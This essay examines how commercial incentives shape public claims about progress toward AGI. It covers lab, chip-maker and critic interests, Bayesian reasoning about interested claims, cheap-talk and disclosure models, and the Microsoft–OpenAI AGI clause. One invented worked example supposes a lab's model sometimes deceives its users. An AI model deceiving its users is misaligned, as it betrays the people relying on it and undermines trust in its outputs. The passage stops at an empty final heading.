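# How Commercial Incentives Shape Public Claims About Progress Toward AGI

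## Public claims about AGI and who gains from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed definition or test. Several companies are trying to build it, and forecasts of their success help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy. Much of what the public hears about their progress comes from people with money or influence at stake, including the companies, their suppliers and investors, and their critics, some of whom have something of their own to sell. As a result, people arguing about AI progress often explain why somebody made a claim and think they have settled whether it is true.

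### The basic terms

A model could meet one definition of AGI and fall far short of another. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) compares OpenAI's charter definition, which is based on economically valuable work, with Google's, which is based on mimicking the cognitive abilities of the brain. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of a standing panel, sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the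 cost of the human labour.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Leach objects to the word "lab", arguing that these organisations are closely tied to the largest technology companies and often do product development rather than science. The objection is fair, but the term is still in common use.

Labs build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or coding jobs, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. A lab can report progress at either stage, and improvement in one set of figures does not necessarily mean improvement in the other. People mostly compare finished models using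 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The company that sells the model also writes and publishes its system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks.

### Five kinds of claim

Public statements about progress mostly take one of these forms:

- AGI has arrived. Huang wrote this on X in September 2026 about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).
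- AGI will arrive by some date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it "could come as early as 2026", a forecast that Barfield reported in *Startups and academics clash* (2025).
- A model can do something. OpenAI launched Astra with claims of record scores on several benchmarks, among them FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.
- Models cannot do something. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that large language models will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina recounted in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).
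- Models are dangerous. Jacob Coxon, resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) covered the next day.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark. Huang did not define AGI in his post, so no evidence could count against his claim. Amodei's forecast used the word "could", so nothing that happens by the end of December can disprove it. On Huang's reading, the forecast has already come true.

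The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, offers a rough comparison for claims that put a date on AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. That is much later than 2026, but the definition was strict and the panel answered before Astra came out. Progress already seems to be outpacing the panel's short-range forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

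### Who speaks, and what they gain

Lawmakers often hear from people in industry. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Outside such hearings, a wider range of speakers promote more varied beliefs.

| Who speaks | A claim that helps them | What they gain if people believe it |
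|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | AGI is near and our model leads | Investment, customers, recruits, a say in the rules |
| Chip makers | AGI is here and needs more chips | Orders, and a higher value for any shares they hold in AI companies |
| Cloud companies that own stakes in labs | Our partner's models are the best | A more valuable stake, and more rented computing |
| Companies behind the frontier | AGI is a marketing word | Customers who see no need to pay for the leading model, and patient investors |
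| Founders betting on a rival technique | Current methods have hit a limit | Capital and researchers that would otherwise go to the labs |
| Short sellers and others who bet on falling prices, such as Michael Burry | AI shares cost too much | A profit when the shares drop |
| Evaluators and campaign groups | Models need testing or restraint | Grants, access to models, supporters, influence on law |
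| News publishers | Something dramatic has happened | Readers, subscriptions and advertising |

Many of these speakers have more than one interest. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, The Next Web reported, so Huang gains from a popular OpenAI model through both Nvidia's sales to OpenAI and its stake in the company. Nvidia's shares still fell 2% on the first trading day after his post, while those of CoreWeave, a computing company that depends far more on OpenAI, rose 15%.

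Microsoft backs OpenAI and profits from its success, but its contract with the lab long gave it a reason to deny that AGI had arrived. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* grouped his remark with similar ones from others in the industry. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce called AGI talk "hypnosis", Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI was "not a super useful term", and Amodei said he had always disliked the term. Gizmodo guessed that the companies were playing down AGI because they had found it out of reach. By September, however, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was welcoming people to "the AGI era".

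Critics and researchers have interests too. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it; the article also recommends their book, *The AI Con*. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a grant from Open Philanthropy to survey economists, AI company employees and three other groups. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Even so, the median respondent in every group forecast annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with official and private baselines of about 2%.

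News publishers can profit from both AGI claims and suspicion of them. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) began an article about Coxon's resignation with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". The post had already passed 150 million views, and the article stood to gain some of that traffic. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* appealed to suspicion instead, saying in the headline that Huang seemed to be selling chips.

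### A sceptic with a company: Yann LeCun

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and spent 12 years at Meta. He left to build Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which works on "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. In its first three months, AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Nvidia was among the investors, so it now has money in both the leading language-model company and a startup whose founder thinks language models are a dead end.

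AMI's value depends heavily on the claim that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence by themselves. If they can, much of the reason to fund a different technique disappears. So when LeCun says they cannot, he is giving a scientific opinion and also making the case for investing in AMI. His other public remarks often help AMI too. In June 2026 he called Elon Musk's xAI a "failure" and warned that the labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, pointed to the $1 billion behind LeCun's own bet.

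Yann LeCun has more to lose by changing his mind about language models now that he has a company, AMI, but he held his view before then. In February 2025, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI. Meta was building such models itself, so the remark did not obviously help his employer. Many academics shared his doubts. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since that survey, so it is better evidence of where LeCun's opinion came from than of whether it is right today.

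### Three routes from an incentive to a claim

The crudest form of commercial influence on AGI claims is deliberate overstatement, in which speakers claim more than they believe. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", and that talk of danger was a way to make the public dependent on them. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) develops this charge into a theory in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that people use hype deliberately and that AGI suits this purpose unusually well, because promises about a vague and distant future are nearly impossible to verify now and can keep attracting money for years. The evidence is a series of public statements and documents from AGI leaders. These can show that a promise is vague and benefits the person making it, but they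 do not establish what that person privately believed, which the charge of deliberate overstatement depends on.

Public claims can emphasize some results over others without saying anything false. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, the foundation ARC Prize published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI 3 benchmark, 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in the foundation's standard one. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. Both scores are accurate, but people who hear only the first will have a very different impression of the model from people who hear only the second.

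A company can also emphasize the risks of its technology over the benefits, which a salesman would not choose to do. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical study of how AI companies describe the future, quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei explained why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. He wanted to "maximize leverage" by concentrating on risks, and he worried that companies praising their own technology "can come off like propagandists". He then described the benefits at length, which the study treats as disowning hype while practising it. Whether or not that reading is right, Amodei openly described choosing what to stress.

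Some people sincerely believe the claims they make about AGI, and joined or invested in AI companies because they already held those beliefs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for a company pursuing them. Investors select themselves in the same way. Someone who expects AGI soon buys shares, and to outsiders the shares then seem to be the reason for the belief. When LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", he implied that Amodei means what he says.

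AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tried to estimate the effect of selection bias using an older collection of forecasts. Median forecasts from people working on AGI were about two decades earlier than those from other AI researchers. Self-selection could explain this gap, but expertise or self-serving bias could too, so AI Impacts treats the gap as a probable upper bound on the selection effect.

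### Evidence that would tell them apart

Private records are the best test for deliberate overstatement, but they rarely become public. Some did in May 2026, when a federal jury in California heard Musk's case against OpenAI. Atkins reported in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026) that OpenAI's Brockman wrote in a 2017 journal entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", days after telling Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. His stake is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The entry is good evidence that he was thinking about his own wealth, but it would take an entry in which he doubted AGI to show that he deliberately overstated it.

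The available testimony suggests that some lab leaders understate their fears about AI in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and express more fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. This testimony comes from just two people, both of whom chose to make it public.

What a speaker gives up is also informative. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation there. He still has a financial interest in OpenAI, his previous employer, because he owns equity in it. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it hard to call his warning about extinction a sales pitch for that company, though he could be sincere and still be wrong.

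Dates can help show whether money influenced a sincere belief. An opinion that someone held before having a financial stake in it, as LeCun did before AMI, is probably not a product of that stake. An opinion or definition that changes with the occasion is more suspect. In March, for example, Huang's test for AGI was a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that test in September. Readers can check for selective emphasis by getting the complete set of results, including the runs and settings a company chose not to advertise.

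In surveys, AI industry employees mostly do not forecast faster progress than other experts, as they would if working in the industry inflated people's forecasts or attracted people whose forecasts were already inflated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of computer scientists, economists or policy specialists. Karger and colleagues, who asked mainly about economic effects, likewise found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. The leaders of frontier labs, however, expect significantly more progress than the median expert. They have the most to gain from saying so, and people who strongly believe in such progress are more likely to found these companies in the first place. They have also seen models that nobody outside their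 labs has tested.

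## How much an interested party's claim should change a reader's mind

Readers rarely have enough evidence to tell why the leader of a frontier lab predicts rapid progress. They can still ask how much more likely the leader would be to make the prediction if it were true than if it were false. They can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much to change their minds.

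### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can keep a small company's accounts without help. The lab that built it then announces that it can. This is an interested claim, because the lab gains if others believe it. Suppose the lab would announce this 95% of the time if the model had the ability and 50% of the time if it did not. In 1,000 such cases, the model would have the ability in 200, and the lab would announce it in 190 of those. The lab would also announce it in 400 of the other 800. So 190 of the 590 announcements would be true, and the reader's belief should rise from 20% to about 32%.

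Now suppose the same reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model sometimes deceives its users. The lab would lose customers by publishing evidence of this, so such a result would be a claim against interest, meaning one that hurts the speaker if others believe it. If the lab would publish the result 30% of the time if the model does deceive users and 2% of the time if it doesn't, seeing it published should raise the reader's estimate to about 79%.

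| What the lab does (invented numbers) | Cases where the claim is true, out of 200 | Cases where it is false, out of 800 | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the ability | 190 | 400 | 32% |
| Does not announce it | 10 | 400 | 2% |
| Publishes the weakness | 60 | 16 | 79% |
| Does not publish it | 140 | 784 | 15% |

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by 95/50, or 1.9, in the first example and by 30/2, or 15, in the second. The lab in the second example usually doesn't disclose its weaknesses, but when it does, the disclosure is strong evidence.

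If hearing a claim would raise a reader's belief, not hearing it must lower it. This follows from *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, which states that a rational person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. A lab this eager to announce abilities would almost certainly have announced a real one, so its silence cuts the reader's belief that the ability exists to 2%. Its silence about deception hardly changes that reader's belief about deception, because the lab would probably have kept quiet whether or not there was any to report.

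Nobody knows these probabilities for a real lab, and the results depend heavily on them. If the lab in the first example would make a false announcement only 20% of the time, belief would rise to 54% instead of 32%. Economists have studied for decades what makes false claims more or less common, starting with claims that take no money or effort to make.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. Huang's announcement that AGI has arrived is close to cheap talk because he did not define AGI. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a speaker can convey through cheap talk to a listener who wants a slightly different outcome.

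Jiang (2025) teaches the usual example to accounting students at Duke University in *Module 4*. The truth is a number m, such as the quality of an AI model, that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The speaker knows m, but the listener does not. The listener then chooses a number y, such as how much to invest. The listener wants y to equal m, while the speaker wants it to equal a higher number, m + b, where b is the speaker's bias. The listener's payoff is −(y − m)² and the speaker's is −(y − m − b)², so each does worse the further y is from their own ideal.

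A speaker who gains from overstating progress cannot keep reporting exact numbers honestly. Suppose the speaker's model is at 0.5, and the speaker wants listeners to believe it is 0.1 higher (b = 0.1). If listeners took every number at face value, the speaker would claim 0.6. Listeners would learn to subtract 0.1, speakers would add more to compensate, and eventually listeners could learn nothing from the numbers.

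Vaguer statements can remain credible because exaggerating with them would raise the listener's response further than the speaker wants. Suppose there are only two messages, "low" and "high", with a dividing line at a. A listener who hears "low" chooses the middle of the lower range, a/2, and one who hears "high" chooses (1 + a)/2. A speaker exactly on the line must have no preference between the two messages, so that speaker's ideal response, a + b, must lie halfway between a/2 and (1 + a)/2. This gives a = ½ − 2b, which is 0.3 when b = 0.1. The listener then responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker at 0.2 would like a response of 0.3, which is much nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so truthfully says "low".

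With more messages, the dividing lines follow the formula aᵢ = a₁i + 2i(i − 1)b, and the last line must equal 1. Three messages are impossible when b = 0.1, because 3a₁ + 1.2 = 1 would make the first line negative. When b is 0.25 or more, the line between two messages would be at or below zero, so the listener learns nothing.

A listener can therefore learn from a biased speaker. At b = 0.1, the two messages reduce the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, a cut of 63%. A modest claim from someone inclined to exaggerate narrows down the truth more than a grand one, because "low" covers only 0 to 0.3, while "high" covers 0.3 to 1.

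Many real speakers want to exaggerate by more than the small amount the example assumes. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, points out that talk can convey something only if speakers who know different things want different responses. Cheap talk therefore can't convey quality when every seller wants buyers to think the product is excellent. Founders raising money are often in this position. A founder with a poor model wants the investment as much as one with a good model, so both make the same pitch. A lab selling to businesses has more reason for restraint, since customers who buy on a false promise may not renew.

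Comparisons can be more believable than absolute claims. *Signaling Games*, a survey by Sobel (2007), describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker can credibly rank two things but can't credibly say how good either is. By the same logic, a lab that calls its model better at programming than at legal work makes it more appealing to programmers but less appealing to legal customers. The lab faces no such tradeoff if it calls the model excellent at both.

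Often the listener does not know how biased the speaker is. Jiang describes a study by Morgan and Stocken of stock analysts, some of whom share investors' interests and some of whom do not. In the study's model, analysts can credibly convey bad news but not good news. Similarly, praise for a lab's AI model is weaker evidence when it comes from a researcher who might own shares in the lab, but criticism from that researcher is not. The reverse is true of someone who gains from criticism. Now that LeCun runs a company based on a rival technique, praise from him for language models would be stronger evidence than another attack on them.

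### Evidence that readers can check

Disclosure is verifiable when the listener can check the speaker's evidence, so the speaker can withhold evidence but not fake it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may hide any of them or describe them vaguely, but may not misreport them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

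Suppose four labs privately score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a benchmark, and everyone knows that all four ran it. If none of them publishes, readers can only assume that each scored the average, 60, so the labs with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The average of the two silent labs is then 40, so the lab with 50 publishes too. Readers can now work out that the last lab did badly, and it gains nothing from staying silent. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out.

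Unravelling works best for proof of ability. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, whose performance proves that she can play at least that well but not that she can't play better, since she might have played badly on purpose. Likewise, a lab can prove that its model can solve a problem by publishing the model's solution, but one failed attempt doesn't prove that the model can't solve it, because another harness or more attempts might have worked. This makes it harder to verify that a model lacks a dangerous ability or to establish the permanent limits that some sceptics claim.

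The argument fails when readers do not know whether the evidence exists. Investors, for example, cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why managers hold back facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the earnings themselves.

Suppose, for illustration, that scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely and readers think 75% of labs ran the test. Labs that scored below 33 then do best by staying silent, and readers should guess 33 for any silent lab. Half of the silent labs have a bad score and half have no score, and readers can't tell which are which. If readers thought 99% of labs had run the test, only labs that scored below 9 would do best by staying silent. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* similarly finds that firms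 withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. Readers therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a lab drops a benchmark it has reported for every previous model, but much less reason when a system card omits an obscure test.

The unravelling can also stop if disclosure itself would harm the firm. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* considers information that would reduce a firm's future income if released, perhaps because rivals could use it, which leads managers to disclose selectively. Suppose that publishing a test in full would hurt a lab as much as losing 10 points from its score. Labs that scored below 20 would then stay silent even if everyone knew they had run the test. A lab that cites trade secrets may therefore have an honest reason for silence, but a lab with a bad score can give the same excuse.

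Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, and finds that the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer should therefore assume that each omitted fact is no more favourable than the least favourable one presented. This is a sensible way to read a launch announcement that lists eight benchmarks out of the dozens a lab probably ran.

Readers can assume the worst about an unreported result only if everyone agrees on which results are good. A model's skill at breaking into computer networks may please a defence customer and alarm a regulator, so a lab that does not report its score could be hiding a high one from the regulator or a low one from the customer.

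### Costly signals and reputations

Most corporate claims fall between talk that carries no penalty for lying and evidence that nobody can fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground by adding a direct penalty for lying. One effect is that speakers exaggerate. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, review a related model in which listeners can still work out the whole truth despite exaggeration, provided the scale has no upper limit. If everyone exaggerates by a predictable amount, listeners can correct for it. Sobel notes that when the scale does have a top, the best performers can end up bunched there. "AGI" is close to the top of the usual scale for AI, so companies may apply the term to models of very different ability.

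A speaker can also back up a claim by doing something that would be less worthwhile if the claim were false. The classic example is Michael Spence's model of education, in which employers cannot observe ability directly, but able workers find it easier to earn a degree, so a degree can signal ability. Warranties work the same way. Suppose a vendor promises to pay customers $100 for every task its model gets wrong. The promise costs an average of $2 per task if the model fails 2% of the time and $30 if it fails 30% of the time. If customers will pay $10 extra per task for the guarantee, only a vendor with the more reliable model profits from offering it. A lavish launch event is a weaker signal because it costs the same whether or not the model works. It can still be evidence of quality if only a company with a good product can expect enough repeat business to cover the cost.

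A costly signal shows what a speaker believes, but the belief may be wrong. The shares Coxon gave up are evidence that he was sincere, but how much his warning should change anyone's estimate of the danger depends on what he knew that outsiders did not. Heavy spending on data centres suggests that a company's leaders expect demand for AI, but the signal is weaker if most of the money is borrowed.

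Reputation can make speakers more honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Olszewski in which a speaker who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything. But people also want to seem knowledgeable. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) study experts whose only aim is to look well informed. These experts can credibly convey the direction of what they know but not its strength, and their forecasts are less precise than honest ones would be. So a commentator with no financial stake in AI could still give a distorted account of it in order to seem knowledgeable.

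Also, reputation deters false claims only if someone can later check them against what happened, so a forecast as hedged as Amodei's puts little of his reputation at risk. But Farrell and Rabin suggest that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie, which is one reason not to assume that an interested speaker would make a false claim every time.

### Dismissing a claim because of its motive

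Concluding that a claim is false because the speaker would have made it anyway is a mistake philosophers call a circumstantial ad hominem. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the lab in the first example would announce the ability 95% of the time whether or not the model had it. The announcement then gives no evidence either way, and the reader should return to the original 20%. Belief should drop below 20% only if the lab is more likely to make the announcement when it is false, which would be unusual.

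Motive matters even less when the speaker provides proof. Suppose a lab claims that its model can prove a certain theorem, and publishes a proof that a computer program has checked line by line. Say there is a 40% chance of seeing such a proof if the claim is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false, perhaps because of a bug in the checker. The reader's belief in the claim then rises from 20% to 99%. A lab with a stronger commercial motive might be twice as likely to publish such a proof whether or not the claim is true, which would leave the result unchanged. But the proof does not show how much human help the model had. Readers still depend on the lab's word for that, so its motive matters as much there as it would without the proof.

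Experiments are less secure than proofs because a company can choose which ones to publish. Suppose a test wrongly finds an ability 5% of the time. A lab that runs 20 independent versions of it has a 64% chance of getting at least one false success, and a lab with something to sell is more likely to publish that one and leave out the rest. If an outside team repeats the published test, the chance of a false success is again 5%, whatever the lab wanted. Repetition won't fix a badly designed test, but anyone can criticise the design without discussing the lab's finances.

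The buyer in Milgrom's model strikes the right balance, considering the salesman's motives when inferring what a vague report omits but fully accepting an exact report backed by evidence. The same rule applies to sceptics. The $1 billion invested in LeCun's company is a reason to discount his unsupported assertions about language models, but it doesn't make a technical argument wrong or invalidate an experiment that others have repeated. Disputes over motive, like the one that followed Apple's 2025 study of reasoning models, are most useful when they lead people to look for missing results.

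It is still reasonable to consider motives, because most people cannot check a mathematical proof or rerun an expensive test and must take somebody's word for even the best evidence. For those readers, the interests of the people who did the checking matter more than the interests of the lab. A rival's confirmation of a lab's result is especially convincing because the rival stood to gain from finding a mistake.

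### When a claim is really against interest

The jump to 79% in the second example depends on the lab having almost nothing to gain from reporting that its model deceives people. If the report also made the model sound powerful, or built support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, the lab might publish on flimsy evidence, and do so 20% of the time when the problem was not real. A reader's belief in the problem would then rise only to 27%, even though the lab published the same result and lost just as many customers.

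A reader needs to know all of a speaker's interests, and how they add up, before calling a claim "against interest". Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and its contract with the lab gave it opposing incentives, so neither praise nor doubt from Microsoft was plainly against its interest. A company may also admit to a small fault now so that people will believe a bigger claim later.

Competing interests can make a speaker more believable. Jiang cites a model by Gigler in which a manager wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news, and the conflict lets the manager credibly disclose a range. In the earlier example of cheap talk, suppose a lab wants investors to rate its model 0.35 too high and regulators to rate it 0.25 too low. Either bias is large enough that the group would learn nothing from a private statement. But if the lab must make one public statement to both groups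 and cares equally about each, its overall bias is the average of +0.35 and −0.25, or 0.05, which is small enough to allow three believable messages. The benefit disappears if the lab can tell each group something different in private, so readers have reason to compare what a company tells its investors with what it tells its regulators.

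## Contracts and definitions that gave the word AGI a price

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. This condition, commonly called the AGI clause, gave a disputed word a cash value. The companies rewrote it several times before dropping it in April 2026, so we can compare what each had at stake with what its leaders said.

### From "pre-AGI" technology to $100 billion

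When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traced the AGI clause in the companies' agreement through OpenAI's web pages in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. By his account, the clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

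OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose desk work makes up 45% of jobs and 60% of wages, and a system outperforms people at all of it but can do no physical work. The system is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system has to outperform an average worker or the best one.

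According to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI until October 2025. A declaration would have freed OpenAI to keep its most valuable technology for itself or license it to others. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model. But OpenAI also had a reason to hold back, because it still needed Microsoft's money and computers.

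In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison quotes these terms from a December 2024 report by The Information, which was based on documents OpenAI gave to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as added to a test based on commercially valuable work, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

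The profit test protected Microsoft, one of the early investors, by letting it keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could generate enough profit to pay it in full. The two sides could still have disagreed about whether a system passed, because one "able" to generate $100 billion need not have earned any of it yet. The test also has little to do with intelligence, since a popular product of modest ability might pass it. A model that made great scientific discoveries would fail if OpenAI could not charge enough for them.

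The companies never published the agreement, so it is hard to tell how much declaring AGI would have been worth. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, Microsoft had much less to lose from an early declaration than Willison's account implies.

Both chief executives played down AGI while the clause was in force. When rumours spread on X in January 2025 that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman dismissed them as hype, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025). His denial is weaker evidence than it first appears, because he gave up very little by making it. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, but it was nowhere near $100 billion in profits, and it spent most of that year negotiating a restructuring that it could not complete without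 Microsoft.

In 2025, Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking." This suited Microsoft, which wanted to stop OpenAI from deciding on its own whether it had reached AGI. The objection was also reasonable, because a company that profits from a claim to have reached AGI should not be the one to judge it.

### An expert panel, and then no clause

Microsoft got an outside check in October 2025. Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on its website, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. It did set out what would happen to Microsoft's rights:

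| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs through 2032, including models built after AGI | Runs through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to the technology, and to offering it to developers through Microsoft's Azure cloud | Ends | Continues |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ends | Runs through 2030 |
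| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends | Continues |

OpenAI therefore still had a lot to gain from a verified declaration of AGI. Microsoft still stood to lose revenue, but it would keep the models, and it now held a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. If news of AGI had raised OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft's stake would have grown by about $13.5 billion. Outsiders can't tell whether that would have made up for the lost revenue, because the companies did not disclose the size of the revenue share in the announcement. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so it might one day want to announce AGI itself.

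On 27 February 2026, the companies confirmed in a joint statement that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". That left the incentives as they were, and readers still did not know the contractual definition.

Two months later, the companies removed the payoff from declaring AGI. Under the terms of 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights, and it has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI could no longer cut its payments by declaring AGI, so Microsoft no longer had to deny AGI to protect them. As a shareholder, Microsoft might even gain if investors believed that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

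### Three claims in two weeks

The next round of AGI claims began on 26 August 2026 with the release of a long interview with Altman. He gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 whose headline puts AGI four months away. The article opens with the date, without defining AGI, and links the date to OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027.

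On the same day, Huang told investors that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks. This is an odd use of the term, since the "general" in AGI is supposed to rule out systems that are good only at certain things. 新智元 also reported him saying that the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. Within two weeks, he announced on X, without qualification, that AGI had arrived. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

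Brockman was more careful at the launch of Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the press briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that when asked whether Astra could herald AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model".

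Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. His test was whether a system learns from its users and adapts to their needs, as people would expect "a real AI" to do. He also predicted that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That prediction is easier to check than the rest, because researchers could survey people on whether their threshold had been crossed.

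### What the end of the clause explains

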